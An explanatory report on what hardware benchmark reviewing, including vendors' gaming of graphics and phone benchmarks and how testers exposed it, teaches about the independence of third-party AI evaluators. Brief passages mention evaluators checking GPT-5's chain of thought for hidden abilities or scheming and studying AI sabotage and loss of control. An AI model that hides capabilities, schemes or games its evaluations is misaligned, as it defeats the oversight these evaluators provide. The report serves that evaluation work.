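# What independent hardware reviewing teaches about keeping third-party AI evaluators credible

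## Who tests hardware and AI models, and what makes a tester independent?

In independent product testing, someone outside the company that makes a product measures how well it works and publishes the results. The practice is decades old in computer hardware. Magazines, websites and video channels test graphics cards, processors and phones, and the vendors (the companies that make those products) sell more when the results are good. Third-party AI evaluators, which are organisations outside an AI developer that test its models or examine its safety practices, are newer. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) dates the company's work with outside testers to the launch of GPT-4 in 2023. AI developers are vendors too, and have the same reasons to want good scores. Hardware reviewers have already faced manipulated tests, pressure on critics and their own mistakes,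 so their record is useful evidence about how outside testing earns or loses trust.

Buyers turn to outside testers because a vendor knows more about its product than buyers do and has a stake in how it is judged. A chip maker runs a new card through many games before anyone else can test it, then chooses which results to advertise. The gap in knowledge is wider with AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says that users, insurers, investors and policymakers can see little of how developers build, evaluate and safeguard their most capable systems. It adds that a careless developer can therefore make claims similar to a careful developer's while spending less on safety work.

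### One graphics card launch

In May 2025 Nvidia launched the GeForce RTX 5060, a graphics card for mid-priced gaming PCs. Its generation is still current. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA RTX 60 "Rubin" Plans Reportedly Take Shape*, from December 2026, relays rumours that the next will arrive in 2028.

Before a launch, the vendor normally lends or gives each reviewer a unit, called a review sample, and sets an embargo, which is an agreed time before which no reviewer may publish. The RTX 5070 had followed the usual order two months earlier. TweakTown's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5070 reviews go live on March 4* reported that the embargo was due to lift on 4 March and the card was due to go on sale on 5 March, which gave buyers a day to read the reviews.

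Reviewers have reasons to like embargoes, even though embargoes restrict them. In The FPS Review's *No GeForce RTX 5060 Review On Launch Day, No Driver*, the veteran reviewer Brent Justice calls a common publication time "a great equalizer". Without one, reviewers would race to be first and publish careless test results. The weeks before an embargo lifts also give them time to find faults and raise them with the manufacturer.

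Reviewers received samples of the RTX 5060 before launch, but Nvidia held back the driver from most of them until 19 May, the day the card went on sale, when many were heading to the Computex trade fair in Taipei. A driver is vendor software that lets a computer use a piece of hardware, and it can change how the hardware behaves in a test. Without it, a new gaming card hardly works. Reviewers usually get a press driver early, and TweakTown's *GeForce RTX 5060 reviews to arrive after launch* notes that the public version differs from it little, if at all. Justice had the card but could not test it. He worried that shoppers would see a new card in a store, assume it must be good, and have no independent figures to compare it with others at the same price.

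A few reviewers did get an early driver, on conditions. Slashdot's *Nvidia's RTX 5060 Review Debacle Should Be a Wake-Up Call*, quoting The Verge, lists them: five specific games, at 1080p resolution, with fixed graphics settings, against two weaker cards. Any hardware benchmark involves roughly these choices. A benchmark is a fixed set of workloads, the tasks a product must perform in the test, which here are game scenes. Its score, often in frames per second, lets a reader compare one card with another. Whoever picks the workloads and the rival products strongly influences the result, even if the reviewer measures honestly. A vendor may also engage in benchmark gaming, which means raising a score in ways that do not improve the product in ordinary use.

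### The testers

Several kinds of institution test hardware. One is the magazine laboratory, such as PC Magazine's PC Labs, which has tested computers and accessories since the 1980s. The magazine, now online only, publishes the measurements with its reviews. The website TechPowerUp publishes graphics card reviews, a database of graphics chips and GPU-Z, a free program that identifies the card inside a machine. The YouTube channel Gamers Nexus publishes long videos built around its own test charts. The benchmark maker UL Solutions sells 3DMark, a program that draws fixed 3D scenes and turns the result into a score, and leaves most of the testing to others. Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, buys products in shops as an ordinary customer would and publishes ratings of laptops and phones as well as cars and washing machines.

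Fewer organizations test AI models than test hardware. METR, a nonprofit, studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps. It publishes measurements of what these agents can do and has published reviews of developers' own risk reports, including one Anthropic wrote in 2025 on the risk of sabotage by its models. Irregular, a security company, tests how well models can hack and has published an assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5. Researchers at Princeton University run the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which publishes the scores and running costs of AI agents on a range of benchmarks. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tests models before and after release and publishes its results, a report on trends, and guidance for other evaluators. It belongs to a network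 of ten such bodies, including those of Japan, Kenya, the United States and the European Union.

Hardware reviewers are numerous enough to check one another's work. When Justice wrote about the missing driver, he could link to eleven other outlets and channels covering the same story that evening. If a reviewer publishes an odd figure, a dozen others will soon have published measurements of the same card. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) describe the pool of qualified AI evaluators as small and overlapping heavily with the staff of the leading developers, which leaves fewer people to catch an error or a lenient judgement.

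### What an AI evaluator gets to test

Here the product is a model, a program whose behaviour comes from training on large amounts of data. Most evaluators reach it through an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send requests to the developer's servers and receive the model's answers. Some test a checkpoint, a saved stage of the model's training, which may differ from the version customers eventually get. Some can also read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

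An evaluator testing a model through an API has less control over the product than a hardware reviewer with a card in a test bench, because the model stays on someone else's machines and the operator can change it or the service around it. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, to which UK AISI belongs, warns that commercial providers may vary what they offer for the same model, such as how much text it can take in at once. It recommends checking that early results roughly match the developer's own scores or other published ones, and investigating large gaps. This is sensible advice, but it means that outside evaluators rely partly on the vendor's figures to judge whether their own tests are working.

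The network uses "evaluation" for a set of tasks presented to a model, and notes that others call this a "benchmark" and use "evaluation" for the whole testing activity. This report uses "evaluation" in the wider sense because it is more convenient here, and "benchmark" for the fixed test, as in hardware.

### Comparing models and assessing safety

AI evaluators do two different jobs. One is comparing the capabilities of released models, which closely resembles product reviewing. The evaluator gives publicly available models the same tasks, scores them the same way and publishes a table that helps people choose. The technical arguments are similar too. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science holds that scoring should always be the same for every model, but is less strict about prompts, because a prompt that suits a model badly shows little about what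 that model could do. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators who compare systems fix the tasks, scoring and budget in advance, and report the harness, the surrounding software that gives a model its tools and memory. Changing the harness altered both the score and the cost on one of HAL's benchmarks.

The other job, which is much less like reviewing hardware, is to assess a developer's safety. Evaluators check whether a model could give real help to someone planning a cyberattack or a biological weapon, whether its safeguards work, and whether the company's own reasoning about the risk is sound.

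A hardware reviewer wants to know how a product performs in normal use. A safety assessor often wants to know the most a model can do for a determined user, which is much harder to establish. OpenAI cites a UK AISI test of hacking skill in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the top of the range tested, so the score is only a lower bound, and nobody knows how much more the model could do. Overclocking a graphics card also reveals extra performance, but seldom that much.

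Much safety work also concerns unreleased models. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave outside teams early checkpoints. Those working on hacking and biology tested the model with and without its protections. Several other teams read its chain of thought for signs that it was hiding its abilities or scheming. Sometimes outsiders review a developer's tests instead of running their own. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, OpenAI retrained it to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, to learn what a malicious user might achieve. Few organisations outside the big developers could repeat that experiment, so OpenAI asked outsiders to review its method. It changed the procedure in response, and recorded which recommendations it adopted and why it rejected others.

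Brundage and colleagues would go further and have auditors examine the whole company, including its information security and decision-making, because a model can do harm inside a company that never sells it. Hardware reviewing has no real counterpart to this. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, also separates safety from performance, and left general performance evaluations out of its 2025 account of third-party safety assessment.

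Testing unreleased AI models involves secrecy, whereas Justice could tell his readers that he had the card. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) sets out six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest end, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename.

A bad graphics card costs its buyer some money, and thousands of owners can repeat a frame-rate test in the week after launch. An unsafe model may harm people who never chose to use it, and they cannot rerun a test on a checkpoint that only a few outsiders saw. They have to take the assessor's word, so the assessor's independence matters more than a hardware reviewer's.

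The jobs overlap in places. METR's best-known measurement estimates the longest tasks, measured by how long they take humans, that an AI agent can complete at a given reliability. It compares models and also provides evidence about risk.

### Three parts of independence

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines an evaluation as independent if the evaluators use their own judgement about methods and findings, and can communicate the results, without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the resources. It also requires that evaluators be able to run and repeat the tests, and to continue their work over time.

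Adan and colleagues describe a case in which participation fell short of this. In a 2025 joint exercise on AI agents, Kenya's AI Safety Institute wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test material into Kiswahili. The report lists its staff as authors. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya ran a model itself, so it is unclear whether the Kenyan team could have repeated the evaluation alone.

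According to Kalkar and colleagues, the leading AI companies largely control what outsiders assess, who does the testing, who pays, what becomes public and how people interpret it. Three questions cover most of this, and they apply equally well to testing a graphics card: who pays the tester, who controls access to the product, and who decides what the tester publishes.

Money is the most familiar threat to a tester's independence. The FPS Review may earn a commission when a reader buys through its links. METR relies on donations and takes no funding from AI companies, though it uses free tokens from them. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, never on condition of a particular result, and some decline. Even without such a condition, a tester who needs the next contract has a reason to be lenient.

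A vendor that controls access decides when a tester gets the product, in what version and on what terms. Those terms can include the choice of workload, as with the five permitted games. Consumer Reports avoids this problem by buying the products it tests, though it publishes later than reviewers who had samples. An AI evaluator can do much the same with a released model by paying for the API, but it can't buy access to an unreleased checkpoint. Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user, and that evaluators depend on the companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer's offices or systems under agreed terms. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that too much developer control over these evaluators' access,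 notes or records could undermine the result.

An ordinary embargo sets when a review appears and leaves its content to the reviewer, but contracts for AI safety work can give the vendor some control over the content too. OpenAI reviews and approves what its assessors publish, for confidentiality and accuracy. Some agreements also contain a redaction right, which lets the vendor have information removed from a report before publication. Such removals can be justified, because a full account of how a model helps with a weapon would itself be dangerous.

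A tester can be independent in one of these respects and dependent in another. METR takes no money from developers, but it can't examine an unreleased model unless a developer gives it access. Calling a tester "independent" is therefore of little use without specifying in what respect. Illinois, for example, will require large AI developers to undergo annual audits from 2028 by outside auditors who are financially independent of them.

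These three questions don't cover every influence on an evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues report a concern that evaluators and developers' staff often share friends, professional networks and views about which AI risks matter. An evaluator with its own funds, full access and an unrestricted right to publish could still overlook the same problems as the developers' staff.

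## How did vendors game hardware benchmarks, and how were they caught?

A vendor that has no say over a reviewer's tests can still prepare for them, because reviewers tend to use the same few well-known programs. Since at least the 1990s, some makers of graphics chips and phones have shipped software that checks whether one of these programs is running and behaves differently if it is. Some of this software skipped part of the work or lowered the picture quality, and some let a chip use far more power than usual. Testers usually caught this by running a copy of the test that the software could not recognise and comparing its score with the original's.

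### Drivers that looked for a name

Raymond Chen (2012), in *What were the tests that WinG did to evaluate video cards?*, recalls a conversation from about 1995 with a developer who wrote benchmarks for video cards. The developer had found a driver that compared each piece of text it was asked to draw with "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", a sentence that benchmarks often used. When the text matched, the driver drew nothing three times out of four, which raised its measured speed fourfold. Another driver checked whether the running program was named TUNNEL.EXE and, if so, switched on optimisations for that benchmark alone. Chen is repeating someone else's findings from memory and names no vendor, but his examples cover the two basic ways to recognise a test, by name and by content.

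ATI's driver for the Radeon 8500 graphics card was harder to judge because the program it detected was a real game. Many reviewers tested cards with Quake III Arena, a popular shooter. In October 2001 the website HardOCP tested the card with a renamed copy of the game. According to the news site Neowin, a small utility changed every "Quake" in the program file to "Quack". Quack ran about 15% slower than Quake on the same computer with the same driver. The renaming had not changed the work the game gave the card, so the driver must have been responding to the name.

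The disguised game also looked slightly better. The Register's *Don't give a frag about ATI's Quake III driver tweaks* explains that the driver had been lowering the quality of textures, the images that cover surfaces in a scene, probably by compressing them more. Smaller textures use less memory and take less time to move. ATI told nobody about this until critics challenged it. Shacknews' *ATI Cheating Benchmarks* reports secondhand that ATI admitted tuning the driver for Quake III because reviewers used the game as a benchmark, and giving up image quality to gain speed.

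ATI then removed the texture reduction. In *RADEON 8500*, a review for the website Tom's Hardware, Weinand greyed out the older driver's scores because readers could not compare them directly with the new ones. With the revised driver, the card was practically level with its rival, Nvidia's GeForce3 Ti500.

Renaming a program is easy, and any reader with the same card can repeat the test. But a drop in speed shows only that the driver treats the program differently, and there can be innocent reasons for that. John Carmack, the programmer behind the Quake games, wrote in November 2001 that drivers sometimes have to guess which program is running to work around bugs in established software (reproduced in Slashdot's *Carmack On ATI's Driver Modifications*). In ATI's case, screenshots supplied the missing evidence. Renaming also fails to expose a driver that identifies programs by something other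 than their name.

### Nvidia and 3DMark03

Futuremark designed 3DMark03, the 2003 version of its graphics benchmark, to give every graphics card the same work. The program drew four game-like scenes, called game tests, and moved the camera through each along a fixed path. Reviewers and PC makers relied heavily on the score. Nvidia accused Futuremark of bias and left the paid programme through which hardware companies helped fund and specify the benchmark. TechSpot's *Futuremark disabling certain NVIDIA driver results* describes an early dispute in which Futuremark stopped publishing scores from three Nvidia drivers because it could not verify the effects of their declared optimisations for 3DMark03.

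The magazine ExtremeTech became suspicious when Nvidia's 3DMark03 scores did not fit the results from the magazine's own suite of eight real games. Neowin's *nVidia caught cheating again* quotes the magazine's testers as saying they first attributed the mismatch to shaders, because 3DMark03 used them and seven of the eight games did not. Shaders are small programs a graphics chip runs to work out the shape and colour of what it draws.

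They found a different cause by moving the camera off its normal path. Members of Futuremark's programme had a developer's version of the benchmark with a "free camera", which they could steer anywhere while the scene was running. The pictures looked almost right along the usual path, but away from it the sky stopped at a sharp edge and stars smeared across space. ExtremeTech and another site, Beyond3D, published screenshots.

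Futuremark's *Audit Report* (2003) identified eight places where Nvidia's drivers recognised part of the benchmark. After recognising it, the drivers saved work in several ways:

- **Clip planes.** A clipping plane is an invisible boundary beyond which the card draws nothing. In game test 4 the driver added two of them, just outside what the standard camera could see, so the card never drew the rest of the sky.
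- **Skipped buffer clears.** A card composes each picture in an area of memory called the back buffer and wipes it before starting the next one. The driver ignored some of the benchmark's instructions to wipe it.
- **Replaced shaders.** The driver appeared to throw away the shaders for the water and sky in game test 4 and run faster ones of Nvidia's own. The result looked similar to the intended picture without matching it. On some systems the new water shader more than doubled the frame rate in the early part of the test.

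The buffer clears are the most revealing. Part of game test 2 takes place in space, where skipping the clear leaves smeared stars, so the driver resumed clearing whenever the standard camera showed space. A tester who kept the free camera outside the spaceship could see the smearing start and stop in time with the standard camera's shots, even though those shots were no longer on the screen. It is hard to see what use this could have outside 3DMark03.

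To measure the effect, Futuremark made a version of the benchmark that the driver could not recognise. The driver identified the tests mainly by their shaders, so in most cases Futuremark only had to swap two registers, the slots where a chip holds values while it calculates. The shader still did the same calculation, but its code no longer matched the code the driver checked for. Futuremark released the altered version as build 330 on 23 May 2003.

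On a GeForce FX 5900 Ultra with Nvidia's 44.03 driver, the score went from 5,806 in the old build to 4,679 in the new one. Futuremark called this "a 24.1% drop", which is a mistake. The difference is 1,127 points, and the percentage depends on the score it is divided by:

1,127 ÷ 5,806 = 19.4%

1,127 ÷ 4,679 = 24.1%

The score therefore fell by 19.4%, and the inflated score was 24.1% higher than the genuine one. Both figures describe the same gap, so a reader comparing scandals needs to know which one a tester has used. HardOCP's 15% was a fall from the inflated speed, which means the inflated speed was about 18% higher than the genuine one.

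If the new build had simply been more demanding, other companies' cards should have slowed down too, but Futuremark found that they stayed within its 3% margin of error. This argument depends on the altered test requiring exactly the same work, which is fairly easy to arrange with a shader. It is harder with a question for an AI model, because rewording the question may change its difficulty.

ATI's overall score fell by only 1.9%, which would have passed as noise if Futuremark had not also checked the individual tests. Almost all of the fall came from an 8.2% difference in game test 4. ATI spokesman Chris Evenden confirmed in The Register's *ATI admits it 'optimised' drivers for 3DMark 03* that the company had reordered the instructions in the water and sky shaders to suit its chip. He maintained that the new shaders were mathematically identical to Futuremark's and that the picture was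 exactly as intended. ATI still promised to remove the changes because people could use them to question its results. The Register doubted that ATI would have mentioned the changes if Futuremark had not found them.

Futuremark also used the affair to defend purpose-built benchmarks against critics who wanted reviewers to test only with games. A driver can recognise a game's built-in benchmark, speed it up and switch the changes off when someone plays the game. Proving this usually requires the game's source code, which studios rarely want to show outsiders. Futuremark had a commercial reason to make this argument, but the free camera supports it, because few ordinary games came with a tool like that for inspecting the driver's output.

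### Phones that ran faster during tests

Phone makers later raised scores without changing the work the benchmark did. A phone normally limits its chip's speed and power to save the battery and keep the case cool. If it relaxes those limits when a benchmark starts, the benchmark still runs every instruction correctly, but its score reflects a level of performance that other apps don't get.

In *They're (Almost) All Dirty*, written for the review site AnandTech, Shimpi and Klug (2013) checked how thirteen phones and tablets behaved in seven benchmarks. Eight of the devices, made by Asus, HTC, LG and Samsung, recognised at least one benchmark and immediately ran the processor at full speed with every core switched on. In other apps, the processor would have sped up gradually as the work increased. One version of Samsung's Galaxy S4 had also raised its temperature limit during some benchmarks,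 which let the graphics chip run faster.

The gains were mostly small. On Samsung's Galaxy Note 3, the graphics test Basemark X ran 3.3% faster under its own name than under a false one, and 10% faster in a version that did not draw to the screen. A processor test, AndEBench, gained 4.4%, but Shimpi and Klug had used a newer edition of the program as the disguised copy, and some of the gap came from differences in how the two editions were compiled. They thought phone makers bothered because many rival phones used the same chips, so a few extra per cent could give a phone a marketing advantage.

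Ars Technica found a larger increase on the same phone, about 20% in the multicore test of the benchmark Geekbench 3, according to MacRumors. Its reviewer Ron Amadeo took Geekbench apart and rebuilt it under the name Stealthbench. Pixel Envy's *Note 3's Benchmarking "Adjustments" Inflate Scores* quotes his finding that all the cores stayed locked at 2.3 GHz with Geekbench open, while with Stealthbench the phone could slow them down or switch them off as it did for any other app. Amadeo contrasted the phone's special mode with Intel's Turbo Boost, which also raises a processor's speed for a while but does so for any program that needs it.

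Primate Labs, which makes Geekbench, then built a detector into the program. Each result that a user uploaded included a report on whether the device had boosted its speed. Primate Labs' *Combatting Benchmark Boosting* (2014) lists ten Samsung and Sony devices that boosted, based on thousands of these reports. For both makes, the boosting began with Android 4.3.

Huawei's case in 2018 involved much bigger differences. In *Huawei & Honor's Recent Benchmarking Behaviour*, Frumusanu and Cutress (2018) noticed odd results from the Honor Play, a phone from Huawei's sub-brand, and tested it with private copies of benchmarks that the phone could not recognise. In one graphics test, the phone drew 66.54 frames per second with the private copy and 127.36 when it recognised the benchmark. Power use rose from 4.39 to 8.57 watts. Both almost doubled, but power rose by slightly more than speed, so the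 chip was slightly less efficient in the mode that produced the better score.

Buyers could not get that speed in ordinary games, because the chip sustained it only in listed benchmarks. Frumusanu reports in *The Raw Benchmark Numbers* that the phone quickly throttled everything else to keep cool, and that the boosted tests soon set off an overheating warning. The boost also hid a real difference between products. Three Huawei and Honor phones with the same chip scored almost identically in benchmark mode. With the private copies, their scores differed because their cases cooled the chip differently, and the largest and most expensive phone, the P20 Pro, did better than the others.

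Huawei's software president, Wang Chenglu, told AnandTech that competitors published unrealistic scores and that Huawei could not stay silent. He also questioned whether benchmarks reflected real use. Even if he was right about his competitors, that did not help customers choose a phone. PC Perspective's *Huawei Kirin Cheating Extends to Geekbench, P20 Pro Tested* (2018) reported the same behaviour in Geekbench. John Poole, Geekbench's developer, had made a private version of the benchmark to check for it.

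UL (2018), the new owner of 3DMark, repeated the comparison in its laboratory and found scores up to 47% higher with the public app than with a private copy of the same tests. It removed four Huawei and Honor models from its rankings. The next day, UL and Huawei issued a joint statement in which Huawei promised to let users turn on the high-power mode for any app. UL kept its rule that a phone may not turn the mode on just because it detects a benchmark.

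Phone makers have not entirely stopped gaming benchmarks. In March 2026 the YouTuber Saityo pointed out unusual results from Nubia's REDMAGIC 11 Pro, a gaming phone. UL Solutions' *3DMark delisting of REDMAGIC 11 Pro phones* (2026) reports that the public 3DMark app scored up to 24% higher than a renamed private copy. Parts of the phone's surface passed 50°C, and UL Solutions advised owners not to run its longer stress tests. Nubia described the boosts as "transparent", according to Android Authority's *Nubia defends the ethics of REDMAGIC 11 Pro benchmark manipulation* (2026). UL Solutions found no way to turn them off in 3DMark.

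### Where optimisation ends

Vendors described much of this as optimisation, and making software run faster is a large part of a driver writer's job. It is hard to decide which optimisations are fair in a test.

Carmack had no objection to changes that always improve speed and have no drawbacks, and he accepted that users might choose to trade picture quality for speed. But he said, "Making any automatic optimization based on a benchmark name is wrong." He argued that a benchmark stands in for a class of similar programs, and that special treatment for one program doesn't show how the others will run. He also said a driver should never break the rules of the graphics standard on its own, even if its developers were sure it would do no harm, because a later version of a game might depend on those rules.

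In its audit, Futuremark gave more weight to the rendered image. It accepted driver changes that did the requested work more efficiently, "since the rendered image is exactly what the developer intended", and objected to changes that reduced the work or its precision. ATI's reordered shaders in 3DMark03 look acceptable by that standard but unacceptable by Carmack's because they helped only a benchmark.

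The Register defended ATI over Quake III. It argued that a graphics card and its driver are one product, and that every buyer received the same driver as the reviewers. It also argued that players often lower the quality settings themselves to gain speed, and that the difference in texture quality was obvious only when its writer enlarged a screenshot to four times its size. This defence is reasonable for Quake III players, who did get the extra frames. But it hardly applies to someone who used the Quake III score to judge how the card would run other games. And if the loss of quality was too small to matter, ATI would have lost little by announcing it.

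These arguments suggest judging a change by whether it leaves the output the same, whether it benefits users outside the test, and whether the vendor disclosed it before someone else found it.

| Case | Same output? | Benefit beyond the test? | Disclosed first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATI, Quake III, 2001 | No, poorer textures | Yes, when playing that game | No |
| Nvidia, 3DMark03, 2003 | No | None shown | No |
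| ATI, 3DMark03, 2003 | Yes, according to ATI | None shown | No |
| Huawei phones, 2018 | Yes | No | No |

Checking that the output is the same is not enough, because Huawei would pass that test. An Intel graphics driver would pass it too. TechPowerUp relayed findings from the website Tech Report that the driver recognised the program 3DMark Vantage and moved some of the graphics work to the computer's main processor. The picture was unaffected, but the score no longer measured the graphics chip alone.

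A benefit beyond the test is the most important of the three criteria, because people read benchmarks to learn how hardware will handle the rest of their computing. But a change can meet this criterion and still mislead. Around 2004, both ATI and Nvidia used a shortcut to reduce the work their cards did when blending textures. A card stores several sizes of each texture, and full "trilinear" filtering always blends the two nearest sizes. The shortcut blended them only part of the time. In Tom's Hardware's *ATI's Optimized Texture Filtering Called Into Question*, id Software, the studio behind Quake, called the shortcut a "cheat" but said it was sensible and had little visible effect.

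Testers could check for such shortcuts by giving each texture size its own colour, which made the blending visible. The drivers hid the shortcut from this check by examining the textures as a program loaded them. This was worse than not disclosing the shortcut, because it made the testers' own inspection unreliable.

Under UL's rule for phones, a device "must run the benchmark as if it were any other application." A laboratory can check whether it does by running a private copy of the benchmark. UL allows special performance modes if they are off by default and the user chooses them.

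Intel's Binary Optimization Tool, released in 2026, is hard to judge by any of these standards. It rewrites the instructions of a finished program to suit certain Intel processors. Primate Labs' *Geekbench 6 and Intel's Binary Optimization Tool* (2026) reports that the tool raised overall scores by up to 8% and scores on some individual workloads by up to 40%. HotHardware's *Geekbench Warns Intel's New Optimization Tool Can Skew CPU Benchmark Results* notes that Intel disclosed the effect in its guide for reviewers and left the tool off by default. However, Intel did not publicly document the techniques, and Primate Labs at first could not tell which uploaded results had used them.

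Primate Labs then examined one of the workloads, which processes high-contrast photographs. Tom's Hardware's *Geekbench investigates up to 30% jump with Intel's iBOT* reports that, over 100 runs, the number of instructions that handle one piece of data at a time fell from 220 billion to 84.6 billion, while vector instructions, which handle several at once, rose from 1.25 billion to 18.3 billion. The workload ran 28.5% faster. Unlike leaving the sky out of a rendered scene, this is a real improvement in the code, and nobody in the dispute has reported a wrong result.

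The objection is that very few other programs get the performance gain. Geekbench was the only supported application that was not a game. The tool also uses a checksum, a number computed from a program's contents, to recognise the exact version it supports. When Primate Labs tried a new version, Geekbench 6.7, the gain disappeared. In PC Gamer's *Geekbench says enabling Intel BOT paints an 'unrealistic picture' of CPU performance*, the company complained that "only a handful of applications" benefited. Compilers tuned to the SPEC processor tests have drawn a similar objection. Geekbench 6.7 now marks runs with the tool as invalid, which seems right for a score meant to predict general performance. If Intel extended the tool to most of the programs people use, Primate Labs would have a much weaker case.

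### Futuremark takes back the word "cheat"

Futuremark abandoned its firm position on Nvidia in less than two weeks. In early June 2003 the two companies issued a joint statement, quoted in The Register's *FutureMark*, in which Futuremark held that "Nvidia's driver design is an application specific optimisation and not a cheat."

The explanation was that different chips need different code to run well. ATI's best chips calculated colours with 24-bit numbers, while Nvidia's could use 32-bit, 16-bit or 12-bit numbers, so no setting made both do exactly the same work. Game developers could write separate code for each, and Futuremark said it would consider doing so in future benchmarks. This is a fair argument for some of the replaced shaders, but it doesn't explain the clip planes or the skipped buffer clears, which saved work only because the driver's developers knew where the camera would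 point.

The Register suspected that Futuremark could not risk antagonising Nvidia, citing comments by 3DMark's producer, Patric Ojala, and that lawyers on both sides had won concessions. Neither suggestion proves why Futuremark changed its mind, but the company was in a weak position because part of its funding came from hardware vendors through a programme that Nvidia had already left. When build 330 came out, Thomas McGuire of TechSpot had complained that Nvidia faced "absolutely no punishment". In the later joint statement, Futuremark also withdrew its verdict against Nvidia.

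Within days, Tech Report found more optimisations in Nvidia's drivers that reduced image quality in the latest build of 3DMark03. The optimisations disappeared when a tester renamed the program, according to Slashdot's *More 'Application-Specific' Optimizations in NVidia Drivers* (2003).

Nvidia's later 45.23 driver brought the high scores back. Tom's Hardware compared it with the 44.03 driver and told readers that the optimisations Futuremark had disabled with build 330 were active again. These are some of its results for the GeForce FX 5900 Ultra, with the percentage changes worked out from them:

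| 3DMark03 test | Driver 44.03 | Driver 45.23 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 4,729 | 5,715 | +20.9% |
| Game test 1 | 160.1 | 169.7 | +6.0% |
| Game test 2 | 37.6 | 42.5 | +13.0% |
| Game test 3 | 30.5 | 33.9 | +11.1% |
| Game test 4 | 19.1 | 33.9 | +77.5% |
| Pixel shader 2.0 | 19.4 | 47.7 | +145.9% |
| Fill rate, single texture | 1,479.9 | 1,479.6 | 0.0% |

Fill rate, which is how fast a card can colour in pixels, did not change. The largest gains came in game test 4 and the pixel shader test, where Futuremark had found some of the most effective substitutions in May. The GeForce4 Ti 4800, an older Nvidia card that could not run either test, gained only 2.4% overall.

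The pattern fits Tom's Hardware's conclusion but doesn't prove it. A general improvement in how the driver ran shaders would also have raised those two results without changing the fill rate. To tell which had happened, someone would have had to alter the benchmark again and check whether the gains remained.

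## What did hardware testers change in their methods afterwards?

In November 2003, Futuremark changed 3DMark03 again to disable any optimisations in existing drivers that targeted the benchmark. From then on, Futuremark's statistics and comparisons included only scores from the new build, 340, run with drivers the company had tested and approved. Reviewers could not rewrite the commercial games they tested with, so they changed how they ran the games and what they measured.

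### Approved drivers

At first Futuremark had dealt with suspect drivers case by case. When it stopped publishing scores from three Nvidia drivers in early 2003, it kept the scores on file and advised people to use officially released or Microsoft-certified drivers, according to TechSpot. In September, after months of talks with the main hardware makers, Futuremark replaced this with four general rules:

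1. A driver may not change the picture quality that 3DMark asks for.
2. A driver may not detect 3DMark, directly or indirectly, unless Futuremark allows it in order to fix a specified hardware error.
3. A driver may not contain optimisations based on data gathered from running 3DMark.
4. General optimisations that help applications as a whole are acceptable only if the picture is mathematically consistent with that of Microsoft's reference rasterizer, a program that draws scenes as the DirectX graphics standard specifies.

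These rules banned every optimisation specific to 3DMark, so it no longer mattered whether Futuremark called one a cheat.

Much of this remains in UL Benchmarks' *Approved drivers*, the current policy for 3DMark. The company tests each vendor's public drivers and can cancel an approval if it later finds a violation. For a major product launch, it will consider an unreleased driver if the vendor delivers it at least seven days before the desired approval date.

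With an approved list, testers don't have to prove that anyone meant to cheat, but somebody still has to notice when a driver breaks the rules. Linux Today's *Intel graphics drivers employ questionable 3DMark Vantage optimizations* quotes The Tech Report as saying that in 2009 AMD, a competitor of Intel, told Futuremark about an Intel driver that shifted graphics work to the main processor. The Tech Report then renamed 3DMarkVantage.exe to 3DMarkVintage.exe and saw a substantial difference in performance.

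Intel replied that the driver did this when the graphics chip was overloaded, and that it did the same for several games, including Crysis. This is a better defence than Nvidia had in 2003, because people playing those games benefited too. But the driver still broke the rules for 3DMark Vantage, quoted by TechPowerUp (2009), which prohibited drivers from detecting the program and altering any part of the workload. None of Intel's Windows 7 drivers was on the approved list at the time.

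Intel handled a similar problem more openly in 2022, when it launched its Arc graphics cards. UL Benchmarks' *Which Intel Arc graphics drivers are approved for use with 3DMark* says Intel told UL in advance that the Arc driver replaced shaders in two 3DMark tests. Intel maintained that the output was accurate to the last bit, but 3DMark still marked the results as coming from an unapproved driver. Tom's Hardware's *Intel Driver Adds Support for High End Cards, Toggle Performance Optimizations* reports that the changes raised benchmark scores by about 15%. Intel then added a switch for these optimizations and left it off by default. UL approved the new driver provided the switch stayed off, and 3DMark's system-information software now checks the setting when a user submits a score.

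### Playing the game instead of watching it

Many games include a benchmark mode, in which a camera follows a fixed path through a scene. This test is easy to repeat but, as Futuremark had warned, a driver can speed up the benchmark without speeding up the rest of the game. With few exceptions, testers at Tom's Hardware instead play each game themselves for about 60 seconds, following a sequence they have chosen, while software records the frames (*The great Bench GPU retest begins*, 2026).

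The site's stated reasons concern relevance more than cheating. A camera floating through a battle may load the card differently from the running and shooting that players do, and watching it doesn't show how quickly the game responds to the mouse. Some important games also have no benchmark mode. As a side benefit, vendors have no published camera path to prepare for, which makes cheating harder. A driver can still detect the game, but any resulting speedup should also reach ordinary players.

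Hand-played tests take far more work, and no two runs are exactly alike. For processors, the site uses built-in benchmarks in about a third of its games. Tom's Hardware's *Behind the scenes of our massive CPU retest for Bench* gives Monster Hunter Wilds and Counter-Strike 2 as examples of games that are otherwise too random to give repeatable results. Readers can also repeat a built-in benchmark at home more easily than someone else's route through a level. Using both methods helps testers notice when a card does unusually well only in the built-in tests, which deserves a closer look. ExtremeTech's suspicions about Nvidia began with such a mismatch.

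### Checking that the pictures match

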